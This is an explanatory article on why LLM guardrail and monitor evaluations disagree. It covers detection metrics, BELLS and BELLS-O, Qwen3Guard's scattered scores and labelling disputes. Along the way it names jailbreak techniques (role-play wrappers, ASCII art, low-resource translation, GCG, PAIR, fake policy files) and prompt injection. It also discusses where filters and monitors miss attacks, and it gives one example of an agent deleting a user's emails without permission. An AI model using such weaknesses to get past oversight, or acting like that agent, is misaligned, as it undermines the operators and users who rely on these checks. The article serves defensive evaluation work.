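# Why there is still no widely accepted methodology for evaluating LLM guardrails and monitoring systems

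## What guardrails and monitors do, and what it takes to evaluate one

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can give help that their developers want them to withhold, such as working malware or instructions for growing a pathogen. Developers train the models to refuse such requests, but determined users still get round that training, so companies also put separate software around the model. A *guardrail* is a component outside the main model that classifies inputs or outputs and can block them. A *monitor* reviews conversations or agent runs, live or afterwards, and flags some of them for action. An agent run is a session in which the model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Some write "safeguards", others "supervision systems", and some use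 "monitor" for filters as well.

A simple way to test a guardrail or monitor is to collect harmful and harmless examples, run the system on them and count its mistakes. But researchers who tested the same guardrail in roughly this way published scores ranging from 33.8% to 94.9%.

### One message, from input to review

Suppose a user asks an assistant for code that breaks into an office router. An input filter checks the message first. If the filter blocks it, the main model never receives the request and the user gets a stock refusal. If the message passes, the main model either answers or refuses based on its training. An output filter then checks the answer, sometimes while it is still appearing on the user's screen. Later, a monitor may review the whole conversation, and perhaps others from the same account, and pass it to a person.

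The user may also disguise the request, say as a scene in a novel. A prompt written to make a model give help it would otherwise refuse is called a *jailbreak*. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, counts an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the text and the main model still produces something harmful.

Deployed systems combine these stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a pipeline in which a fast classifier scans every conversation for biological, chemical or cybersecurity content. This classifier sorts only by topic and passes whatever it flags to a slower "safety reasoner", a model trained to place a response in a taxonomy of threats and block the high-risk ones. For higher-risk uses, further classifiers track the main model's internal activity as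 it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a separate check releases or blocks it. When the model uses tools, another monitor follows its reasoning and actions. Accounts that cross certain risk thresholds go to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to human reviewers.

The router request could therefore pass through half a dozen detectors, each with its own error rate, and a published figure might apply to any one of them or to the whole chain. The right verdict also depends on the user, since OpenAI gives vetted security researchers a more permissive configuration.

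### Four kinds of detector

A *specialised classifier* is a model trained specifically to detect harmful content, jailbreaks or prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page, and meant to take over its behaviour). A much-tested example is Qwen3Guard, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can run. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) states that it was trained on more than 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and some synthetic. It sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode treats "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. The version with eight billion parameters, Qwen3Guard-8B, is the guardrail with the scattered scores.

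A *general-purpose judge* is an ordinary language model prompted to judge whether a text is harmful. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as judges, with instructions but no worked examples. An operator can change a judge's rules by rewriting the prompt, but a judge is usually slower than a specialised classifier. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 guardrails, some of them specialised classifiers and others general-purpose judges. The best of each type detected about the same share of plain harmful content, but the typical specialised classifier was about five times faster.

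An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text. As the main model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe multiplies each list by a set of learned weights, averages the results over the prompt, and raises a flag if the final score is high enough:

$$\text{flag if}\quad \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\right) > \tau$$

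Here $x_j$ holds the activations at token $j$, $w$ and $b$ are the parameters the probe learned in training, $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the *threshold*, the score above which the probe flags an item. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Averaging can hide a few harmful lines in a long harmless document. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, therefore designed probes that pick out the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

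It is less clear how well probes perform on their own. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that they perform worse than classifiers built on a full language model, whereas Kramár and colleagues found their best probes comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as judges. Developers often combine probes with language models. In a *cascade*, the probe passes everything that scores below a lower threshold, flags everything above an upper one, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. One such cascade made fewer weighted errors than a language-model judge alone while using that judge only about 8% of the time. Evaluating the probe by itself would miss most of the cascade's advantages.

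The fourth kind, a *trace monitor*, works on the full record of an application's model calls, tool calls and outputs. *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a monitor is needed because an agent may make a commitment at step 3 and forget to honour it at step 30, which nobody could detect from either step alone. OpenAI's current monitor for tool use in GPT-6 Astra runs alongside the agent's work and can pause or end a conversation, though OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. An earlier monitor, for the coding agents that OpenAI's own staff use, starts only when a session is over. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI built this earlier monitor with its GPT-5.4 Thinking model and has people review the suspicious cases. The four kinds overlap, since a trace monitor can be a general-purpose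 judge applied to a much longer text.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Whatever the detector, a decision to flag or not to flag has four possible outcomes. Waibl and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests. The rates they report, averaged over five runs, correspond to about these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,044 (true positives) | 56 (false negatives, or misses) | 1,100 |
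| Harmless requests | 0 (false positives, or false alarms) | 300 (true negatives) | 300 |

The *detection rate*, also called recall or true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the system flags, here 1,044 of 1,100, or 94.9%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 0 of 300. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here all 1,044. *F1* combines precision $P$ and detection rate $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high, and here it is 97.4%. *Accuracy* is the share of all items that the system gets right, here 1,344 of 1,400, or 96.0%.

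So one run yields 94.9%, 96.0%, 97.4% or 100%, depending on the metric. Some of these metrics can also be high for bad systems. A filter that flagged every message in this test would be useless, but its F1 would still be 88%, because F1 doesn't count true negatives and most of the test items are harmful. Precision, F1 and accuracy all change with the proportion of harmful items, even if the filter's error rates on harmful and harmless items stay the same.

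The threshold matters as much as the formula. Lowering it catches more harmful items but raises more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without a false-positive rate. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of both error rates, and gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, unrelated traffic. A team worried mainly about pathogens might well choose other weights and get a different score from the same probe.

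Terminology also causes some confusion. The "pass guardrail rate" that Wang and colleagues use for attacks is the same as the miss rate. Their "attack success rate" differs from the miss rate because it also depends on whether the main model complies.

### What an accepted method would have to fix

When Dorn and colleagues introduced their benchmark in June 2024, they wrote of such safeguards that "there is no widely recognized methodology to evaluate them". They thought vendors' in-house metrics could not be used to compare products, and the most complete collections of prompt injections were proprietary. They also considered the task difficult because harmful cases are rare among ordinary ones, and people discover new kinds of failure only after a system is in use, so nobody can list in advance everything a safeguard should catch.

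Wang and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2025, calling the field fragmented and finding no comprehensive evaluation framework. In 2026 Waibl and colleagues wrote that a practitioner choosing among guardrails has "no reliable basis for comparison". All three groups were presenting their own frameworks, which is a reason to discount the complaint a little.

An accepted method would have to settle six things, or at least require every evaluator to declare them. One is what is being tested. For example, OpenAI runs one set of jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards and reports the performance of its misuse monitors separately, and neither result can substitute for the other.

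Another is the *policy*, the written or implied rules that say which content counts as a violation. Qwen3Guard's policy lists copyright violation, but none of the eleven categories in BELLS-O is specifically for it. The test data also differs. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline requests, while OpenAI deliberately included borderline cases in the test set for its misuse monitors. Both choices are defensible, but a good score means something different in each case.

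The method would also have to specify the type of attacker, since a fixed list of known jailbreaks is much easier to defend against than a person who sees a refusal and tries again. It would have to specify the metrics too, which for many buyers include speed and price. Waibl and colleagues point out that a system with 95% detection at $1 and 3 seconds per call is no substitute for one with 90% detection at $0.001 and 0.1 seconds.

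Finally, an evaluation has to suit the decision it will inform. An engineer choosing a filter for a busy chat service wants to know about delays and false alarms. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had to advise on whether the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch of Astra, and a ranking of filters would have helped little with that.

The scores for Qwen3Guard-8B show what happens when evaluators settle these points differently. The makers' report, BELLS-O, *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) and *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) all tested the model.

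| Source | Test material | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Public benchmarks of English prompts | Average F1, taking the better of strict and loose mode on each benchmark | 90.0 |
| Waibl and colleagues | BELLS-O input moderation | Detection rate, strict mode | 94.9% |
| Faulkner and colleagues | 13 public safety and security datasets | Accuracy, averaged over the datasets | 68% |
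| Young | 145 newly written prompts | Accuracy | 33.8% |

The four numbers come from different metrics, so they are not directly comparable. Many combinations of misses and false alarms can produce an F1 of 90.0, so readers cannot convert it into a detection rate without the underlying counts.

The other three results can be roughly converted to detection rates, but they still disagree. Faulkner and colleagues also give an average miss rate of 46%, which means a detection rate of 54%. Of Young's 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, so an accuracy of 33.8% means a detection rate between 29% and 36%, depending on how many of the ten harmless prompts the guardrail classified correctly. The same guardrail therefore catches about 95%, 54% or a third of harmful items, depending on the evaluation, and a buyer cannot tell from these figures which result best reflects the traffic their own application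 will receive.

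## What is being tested: a filter, a product or a whole system

Some published scores for guardrails come from tests that researchers designed for language models, such as the widely used HarmBench and JailbreakBench. According to *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), HarmBench covers 510 harmful behaviours, and its makers used it to try 18 attack methods on 33 models. In these tests, the evaluator sends an attack to a model, reads the answer and counts the attack as a success if the answer is harmful. Other people have since run the prompts through a guardrail and reported the share it flagged. Waibl and colleagues argue that this share reflects the model originally under attack as much as the guardrail.

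The way attack prompts are generated can skew a guardrail's test results. GCG uses a model's own gradients to find a string of characters that makes that model comply when the string is appended to a harmful request. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the target complies. Both methods keep what worked on one target, so the resulting collection largely reflects that target's weaknesses. A guardrail could therefore look worse than it is if it shares those weaknesses, or better if it doesn't. The collection also leaves out failed attempts, which a guardrail should stop too. Waibl and colleagues say that a guardrail should block anything that could be dangerous, whether or not the jailbreak works.

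The scoring rules for models don't work for filters either. A model passes if it refuses, whatever the prompt was, but a filter gives no answer to grade, so the evaluator has to decide whether the prompt itself deserved a flag. A list of only harmful behaviours also cannot yield a false-positive rate.

Plain requests are easier to reuse. Waibl and colleagues took some from HarmBench for BELLS-O after checking that they fitted their own categories. They left out prompts that depend on a search against one model, and only imitated the look of a GCG suffix. However, they never checked whether their jailbreaks work on any model. For example, the median general-purpose judge caught only 10.1% of the harmful requests rendered in ASCII art (large letters built out of keyboard characters). Those misses do no damage if the model behind the filter can't read the drawing either, but BELLS-O can't show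 whether that is the case because it tests filters without a model behind them.

### Two benchmarks from one research centre

Even benchmarks designed for guardrails can lead to different conclusions. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris produced two of them, and Hadrien Mariaccia worked on both. In the 2025 benchmark, BELLS, general-purpose judges outperformed the products on the market. The results of BELLS-O, released in June 2026 and since revised, are more complicated.

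| | BELLS (2025) | BELLS-O (2026, revised) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 5 market products, 6 general-purpose judges | 19 specialised systems, 14 general-purpose judges |
| Tasks | Plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, combined | Input moderation, output moderation, jailbreaks and prompt injection, each separate |
| Harmless requests in a jailbreak wrapper | Tested, but left out of the score | False positives if flagged |
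| Main result | One composite score | Detection rate, false-positive rate, speed and cost |

For BELLS, Mariaccia and colleagues assembled 990 plain prompts, a third of them benign, a third borderline and a third harmful. They then disguised them to make more than 5,000 jailbreaks. Most of the harmful ones were stories or role-plays. Others used encodings or reversed text, and 60 came from PAIR. The five products were Lakera Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, LLM Guard, LangKit and Meta's Prompt Guard. The judges were models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a short prompt that asked for a 1 if the text was harmful and a 0 if it was benign. The composite score was

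$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{4}D_{\text{jailbreak}} + \tfrac{1}{4}D_{\text{plain}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-F)$$

where the two $D$ terms are detection rates on jailbroken and plain harmful requests, and $F$ is the false-positive rate on plain harmless ones. A filter that flags nothing scores 0.5, and so does a filter that flags everything.

GPT-4 came first with 0.926. The best product, NeMo, scored 0.820, and its margin of error overlapped with the results of several judges. NeMo is also not typical of the products, because its verdicts came from a general-purpose judge, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. The next product, Lakera Guard, scored 0.810.

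In the paper's ranking table, the headings of the two detection-rate columns are evidently swapped. The table gives LLM Guard a "detection rate" of 79.9% and an "adversarial detection rate" of 0.2%, which would mean it caught plain harmful requests and missed jailbreaks, but the paper's text describes the reverse. A second table breaks down detection of plain requests by type of harm, and its rows average 66.5% for Lakera Guard, 23.4% for LangKit and 86.4% for Mistral Large. The ranking table has nearly the same figures (66.5%, 23.6% and 87.0%) in the "adversarial" column and very different ones in the other. With the headings corrected, LLM Guard caught about 80% of jailbreaks and almost no plain harmful requests. The swap doesn't affect the ranking, because the composite score gives both rates equal weight.

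In BELLS-O, classifiers and judges nearly tie on content moderation only among the leading systems. The best judge on harmful inputs, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, detected 93.5% of them, which is not significantly below Qwen3Guard-8B's rate. But ShieldGemma-2B, a small specialised classifier from Google, detected only 18.3%. The classifiers' fivefold speed advantage partly reflects how the study measured it. Waibl and colleagues ran many of the classifiers on their own hardware, with no network delay, but reached all the judges over the internet. Among systems reached over the internet, most specialised ones answered in 0.21 to 0.34 seconds, and the median judge took just under a second.

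On jailbreaks, BELLS-O compared judges with only five dedicated detectors, and the judges did better. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5%, averaged over four datasets, and wrongly flagged 15.9% of harmless prompts. PIGuard, a prompt-injection detector, caught 72.7% and wrongly flagged 58.5%. The comparison didn't include the moderation classifiers that had done well on plain requests, such as Qwen3Guard, so it doesn't show whether judges beat them on jailbreaks.

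On prompt injection, two dedicated detectors, Lakera Guard and PIGuard, caught 95.6% and 92.1%, while the best judge caught 69.2%. Most of that gap comes from one of the two datasets, where the injected instructions are often not very harmful. Waibl and colleagues had asked the judges whether a text was harmful, so a judge that correctly answered "no" to a trivial injection was marked as missing it. On the other dataset, GPT-5.2 caught 96.0%, close to PIGuard's 99.0%.

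### Why the ranking changed

One likely reason is the choice of systems. Mariaccia and colleagues picked products that an earlier benchmark, GuardBench, had not covered, so they left the Llama Guard and Granite families out of their ranking. They did test Llama Guard 4 on plain harmful requests, where it caught about 63%. Some of the best classifiers in BELLS-O did not exist when they ran their experiments in January and February 2025. But WildGuard, published in 2024, detected 92.5% of plain harmful inputs in BELLS-O with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, so a specialised classifier that could probably have competed with the judges was already available. Mariaccia and colleagues caution that their findings apply only to the systems they tested, though their paper's title makes a broader claim.

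Combining the tasks also lowered some products' scores. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are jailbreak detectors, but half of their detection score depended on harmful requests without a jailbreak. If those requests are dropped and their weight goes to jailbreak detection, LLM Guard's score rises from 0.700 to 0.900 and its rank from ninth to fourth, behind GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. Mariaccia and colleagues defend the broader test by arguing that real filters face all kinds of misuse. That is a good reason to warn someone who plans to rely on one product for everything, but a weaker reason to rank a jailbreak detector by how it handles requests without a jailbreak.

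The recalculated 0.900 is too generous, though, because the 2025 score counted false alarms only on plain harmless prompts. LLM Guard raised no false alarms on those, but in BELLS-O it flagged 57% of the harmless requests that Waibl and colleagues had put into jailbreak wrappers. Neither number is wrong, but the 2025 score alone doesn't show how often the product flags harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers.

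The revision of BELLS-O shows how much grouping attacks can affect results. The June version averaged jailbreaks and prompt injection together and reported a false-positive rate of 54.9% for Lakera Guard. The revised version separates them and reports 81.9% on jailbreaks and 14.4% on prompt injection. The old figure is exactly the average of the five dataset rates in the new tables, so regrouping alone could account for the change. GPT-5.2's detection rate likewise went from 82.4% on the combined group to 90.5% on jailbreaks alone. The June version concluded that no specialised system was competitive in this part of the benchmark. Only after the split could readers see that the two dedicated detectors led on prompt injection.

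Other differences are harder to weigh. The judges in BELLS-O are newer, the harm categories differ, and GPT-4 supplied the first round of labels for the 2025 data, which Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge may have slightly favoured GPT-4. No judge appears in both benchmarks, so nobody can tell exactly how much each difference contributed to the change. Still, the choice of products and the combined tasks seem enough to explain most of the reversal on plain content. On jailbreaks, judges did better in both benchmarks, against much the same kind of product.

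Waibl and colleagues argued in June against composite scores because the right trade-off depends on the application. Their online leaderboard nevertheless ranks systems by an equal-weight mix of all four metrics, though visitors can change the weights.

### Harmful request or suspicious wrapper

Lakera Guard is the hard case. Waibl and colleagues tested it with its default policy, and its detection rate on jailbreaks was the highest of any system. Its results make more sense next to those of GPT-5.2 on the same kinds of prompt:

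| Share of prompts flagged | Lakera Guard | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless requests | 20.3% | 0.3% |
| Plain harmful requests | 89.6% | 89.5% |
| Harmless requests in a jailbreak wrapper | 81.9% | 15.9% |
| Harmful requests in a jailbreak wrapper | 95.3% | 90.5% |

Lakera Guard and GPT-5.2 catch plain harmful requests equally well. They differ most on harmless requests in a jailbreak wrapper, such as an ordinary question inside a role-play or a block of code. Waibl and colleagues label these prompts as harmless, so every flag on them counts as a false positive. If they labeled prompts by the wrapper instead, Lakera Guard would catch about 82% of these prompts and GPT-5.2 would miss about 84%.

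There is a good case for the label they chose. Programmers often paste structured text into chatbots, and novelists set up role-plays. If a filter blocks them, they lose their answer, whatever the detector was meant to detect. Operators can also learn very little about harm from the wrapper. When Waibl and colleagues wrapped requests in formats such as JSON and XML, Lakera Guard flagged all of the harmful ones and all of the harmless ones. With role-plays and similar psychological tricks, it flagged 99.2% of the harmful requests and 94% of the harmless ones. A detection rate of 95.3% is therefore no evidence that the product recognises harmful requests inside jailbreaks.

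But a detector that flags harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers may be doing what its buyer wants. Someone who asks a chatbot for a pancake recipe and tells it to ignore all safety training may be checking whether the trick works before asking for something else. A bank with a customer-service assistant loses nothing by blocking this person. In prompt injection, the wrapper itself is the attack, because instructions hidden in a web page have taken over the assistant even if they only make it write a poem. Mariaccia and colleagues saw no consensus on how a guardrail should treat harmless requests in a jailbreak wrapper. They tested such prompts but excluded them from the score.

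BELLS-O doesn't use the same definition of "harmful" throughout. One of its four jailbreak datasets comes from the jailbreak part of a collection of prompts from real use, and Waibl and colleagues count every prompt in it as harmful for that reason. The median dedicated detector caught 91.8% of these prompts and the median judge 73.1%, whereas the median judge did better on the other three datasets.

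Using a single label for all wrappers is probably a mistake. The BELLS-O wrappers include translation into languages such as Zulu, and a harmless question in Zulu is not an attack. Lakera Guard flagged 20% of the harmless requests in such languages and LLM Guard flagged 36%. Another wrapper is a fake policy file that orders the model to ignore its alignment training, and flagging that is much easier to defend. The 81.9% figure averages over both kinds of wrapper, so it doesn't settle how well Lakera Guard detects attacks. The first row of the table counts against Lakera Guard under either definition, because it contains no wrappers. The product flagged one in five plain harmless requests, compared with none for Qwen3Guard-8B.

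### Where a judge ends and its provider begins

A general-purpose judge is a model with a prompt, and its accuracy can depend heavily on the prompt. Waibl and colleagues tried three prompts on the input moderation data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 74.5% of the items correctly with the shortest prompt and 84.5% with either of the longer ones, whereas GPT-5.2 did best with the shortest, at 93.9%, and fell to 86.1% with one of the others. They gave every judge the shortest prompt to be neutral, and note that this understates what Claude Sonnet 4.6 can do.

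The provider's own safeguards can also affect the results. When Waibl and colleagues sent jailbreaks to Claude for classification, Anthropic's safety classifiers often stopped the exchange and returned an empty reply. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this happened with 4,099 of 21,277 prompts. The researchers counted each stop as a verdict of "harmful". Without the stops, that model's false-positive rate on jailbreaks would be 14.2% instead of 25.6%, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be 3.5% instead of 14.4%. The higher figures are more relevant to an operator who plans to use Claude as a filter, because the stops would block real users too. The lower ones are better for judging how well Claude itself tells harmless from harmful.

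Waibl and colleagues treated written refusals differently. The small open model gpt-oss-20b answered 4,827 prompts with a refusal instead of a 0 or a 1, and the researchers excluded these replies. Counting them as blocks would have cut the larger gpt-oss-120b's lead in jailbreak detection from 18.5 points to 11.1. Both rules are reasonable, since an operator could program a filter to follow either one, but they produce different filters.

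Hosted products also change without notice, so a score describes the product only on the day of the test. Waibl and colleagues ran two rounds of testing about six months apart. Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on plain requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, which they attributed to a probable update by the vendor. GPT-5.2's detection on input moderation fell by 4.3 points, even though they had requested the same dated version of the model, and they could not find the cause.

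### A filter alone or the whole application

All the results so far are for components. They give the chance that one filter misses one prompt. For harm to reach a user in an application with an input filter, a model and an output filter, three things have to go wrong:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{input filter misses}) \times P(\text{model complies} \mid \text{miss}) \times P(\text{output filter misses} \mid \text{both})$$

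A system's overall failure rate depends on how often each layer fails on the attacks that got past the layers before it. Suppose separate tests find that the input filter misses 10% of attacks, the model complies with 20% and the output filter misses 10% of harmful answers. If the layers fail independently, 0.2% of attacks succeed. But a disguise that fools the input filter may also fool the model. If the model complies with 80% of the attacks that get past the input filter, and the output filter misses half of the resulting answers, 4% of attacks succeed, twenty times as many. Component tests cannot distinguish these two cases, however accurate they are, because they test each layer separately.

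One way to get closer to testing a whole system is to include a language model. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to a model, then let each guardrail accept or reject the answer. They also record the delay and how useful the answer still is after filtering. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guardrails they compare, so their ranking deserves some caution, but the set-up is informative. If the model refuses a harmful prompt, the guardrail has nothing harmful to miss, whereas BELLS-O would count a miss if an input filter let the same prompt through.

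Kumar and colleagues' definitions show how easily the two kinds of test can be confused. They describe "residual risk" as the probability that the model generates harmful content and the guardrail then accepts it. But their formula gives the probability that the guardrail accepts an answer, given that the answer is harmful. This is the guardrail's miss rate, and it would stay the same if the model produced harmful answers ten times as often.

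How much a filter adds depends on the model behind it. Mariaccia and colleagues asked models to classify prompts and, separately, to answer them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had correctly classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Using Mistral Large to screen its own inputs could therefore block many harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer. The same filter in front of a model that already refuses most of those requests would have the same detection rate but prevent much less harm.

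Account checks and human review also change what has to be tested, because they deal with people rather than single messages. If a filter catches 90% of harmful messages and the service reviews any account with three flags, a person who needs ten harmful answers to finish a project will almost certainly come under review, provided the misses are independent. But a person who needs only one answer has a one in ten chance of getting it on the first try. The effect of a false alarm also depends on whether it sends a conversation to a reviewer, which takes some staff time, or blocks a message, which leaves the user without an answer. Measuring these effects requires simulated accounts that stay active for days, and reviewers who have realistic workloads and sometimes make mistakes. Neither BELLS nor BELLS-O has them, since both treat every prompt as a separate case.

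A whole-system test can show whether a certain kind of user got harmful help from a particular application before someone intervened. An operator needs this information to decide whether to launch, and a detection rate can't provide it. But if the test goes well, the operator doesn't learn which layer prevented the harm, or whether the filter would still be adequate after a change of model. Operators can easily repeat a component test after such a change, and can use it to compare products and find the part that needs fixing.

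Outsiders can mostly test only individual components, and only those offered separately. Neither benchmark includes Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic runs around its own models and doesn't offer as a separate product, and Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to the in-house monitoring of any large AI company. Outsiders can still send jailbreaks to a public chatbot, but if they get a refusal, they often can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter.

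## Who decides what counts as harmful

To compute a detection rate, evaluators must first decide which items are harmful. Most test sets record that decision as a single label per item, "safe" or "unsafe", which people or language models assigned according to some policy. A guardrail built for a different policy is marked wrong wherever the two policies disagree, even if it works as its makers intended.

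A working guardrail can disagree with a label for three reasons. First, the guardrail and the label may follow different policies. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that deletes emails without the user's permission, which breaks the rules for agents, but a policy about toxic or criminal content may not cover it. Second, the item may be ambiguous. If a user makes a bigoted remark and the chatbot changes the subject, two annotators applying the same policy can disagree about whether the reply was acceptable. Third, the label may be wrong, for example because the annotator rated the user's message instead of the reply.

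Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, similarly distinguish between annotators' mistakes, ambiguous rules and differing values. They argue that mistakes call for better training and quality control, and ambiguity for clearer rules. Where annotators hold different values, somebody has to decide whose view should count. They admit that ambiguity and differing values are hard to tell apart, since clarifying a vague rule often means taking a side.

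People and models often disagree about which answers are harmful. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label answers about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used collection of questions and answers, and each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. BeaverTails comes without detailed guidelines, but people also disagree when they have a written policy. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) had three people label model answers, mostly to jailbreaks, using a safety policy from the industry consortium MLCommons. All three agreed on 87.7% of the answers on average, but on only 64% for Puzzler, a jailbreak that hints at its request instead of stating it. If labelers disagree on about one answer in eight, a gap of two or three points between products may be smaller than the uncertainty in the labels.

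### Strict and loose

Results in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* show how far a policy can move a score. Qwen3Guard's strict mode flags "controversial" items and its loose mode doesn't. These are the F1 scores on English prompts, next to those of a rival guardrail that has only one setting:

| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
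| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode raises its score by 13.9 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by 15.4 on Aegis. If either mode were used for every benchmark, its average would fall from the published 90.0 to about 86, and PolyGuard would rank first. PolyGuard's lead would be less than a point, which is too small to show that it is the better guardrail, but Qwen3Guard's three-point lead in the published table comes entirely from using whichever mode scores higher on each benchmark.

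The arithmetic of F1 also shows how differently annotators treated the same grey area. If a guardrail stops flagging a group of $m$ items, of which $k$ were labelled harmful, its F1 rises only if

$$\frac{k}{m} < \frac{F_1}{2}$$

where $F_1$ is the score before the change. So the labels in ToxicChat must mark fewer than about 35% of the "controversial" prompts as harmful, and those in Aegis more than about 45%.

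Qwen3Guard has the two modes because this conflict had already appeared in other guardrails. WildGuard, for example, fits the labels in Aegis well but flags too much by the standards of OpenAI's moderation dataset. The Qwen3Guard paper suggests that benchmark creators may differ in how far they trust the main model to answer safely. Some let a doubtful prompt through, while others want to stop it even if the answer would have been harmless. That would explain why the modes matter much less for outputs. On seven sets of English responses, Qwen3Guard-8B averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, both above the next best guardrail, WildGuard, at 79.9.

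The makers chose the better mode for each benchmark after seeing the test scores, while the competitors had one setting for all seven. The published average is still partly defensible, because operators know their own policy and can choose the mode to match, so the better mode is closer to what a careful operator would get. But an experiment with the four-billion-parameter version suggests that the third label does little to raise the average unless the mode is chosen separately for each benchmark. A version trained without the label averaged 85.8 on the same benchmarks. The version with it averaged 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode, and 89.4 using the better mode for each benchmark.

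The "controversial" label comes from disagreement between classifiers, not between people. The developers split their training data in half, and on each half they trained two classifiers with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one flagged readily and the other sparingly. Each pair then labelled the other half, and any item on which the two conflicted became "controversial". The category therefore contains items near the classifiers' own decision boundary, which aren't necessarily the items on which any two written policies would differ.

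Policies also differ in which topics they cover, and making a guardrail stricter or looser doesn't resolve that. Qwen3Guard's policy has a category for political falsehoods, and its developers tested it on an in-house set of 1,412 Chinese prompts about politically sensitive topics. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 88.6 in strict mode, while the seven other guardrails scored between 5.7 and 48.3, presumably because they weren't built to block this material. Including that dataset widens Qwen3Guard's lead over PolyGuard on Chinese prompts from about 5 points to nearly 17. The larger lead matters mainly to companies that have to enforce such rules.

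### Correcting labels or replacing them

One way to deal with public datasets that follow different policies and contain mistakes is to relabel them all under one policy. Several teams have done this, using language models for most of the labeling.

In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) relabelled the data for a guardrail they were building at the company FutureAGI. They had found that many of the original labels depended on keywords and ignored context. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason about each item and propose a label, then checked samples of the proposed changes. Gemini's labels differed from the originals on 20.9% of 48,218 texts, changing 9,738 from "failed" to "passed" and only 341 from "passed" to "failed".

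That imbalance could come from bad labels, because keyword matching flags quotations and news reports along with abuse, or from a teacher model that is more lenient than the original annotators. The counts fit both explanations. The 48,218 texts are the training and test sets combined, so Gemini's judgement also shaped the test on which Protect beat WildGuard, Llama Guard 4 and GPT-4.1. Of these models, only Protect had learned from Gemini's labels.

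Suleymanov and colleagues built CourtGuard, a system that retrieves passages from written policies and has one language-model agent argue that an answer is harmful, another defend it, and a third decide. To find out why CourtGuard disagreed with some benchmark labels, they reviewed those cases by hand against policies from MLCommons and OpenAI. They changed a label only if three human auditors all agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. They changed 14.67% of the labels in their BeaverTails sample (about 22 of 150) and 14.44% in their ToxicChat sample (about 39 of 270).

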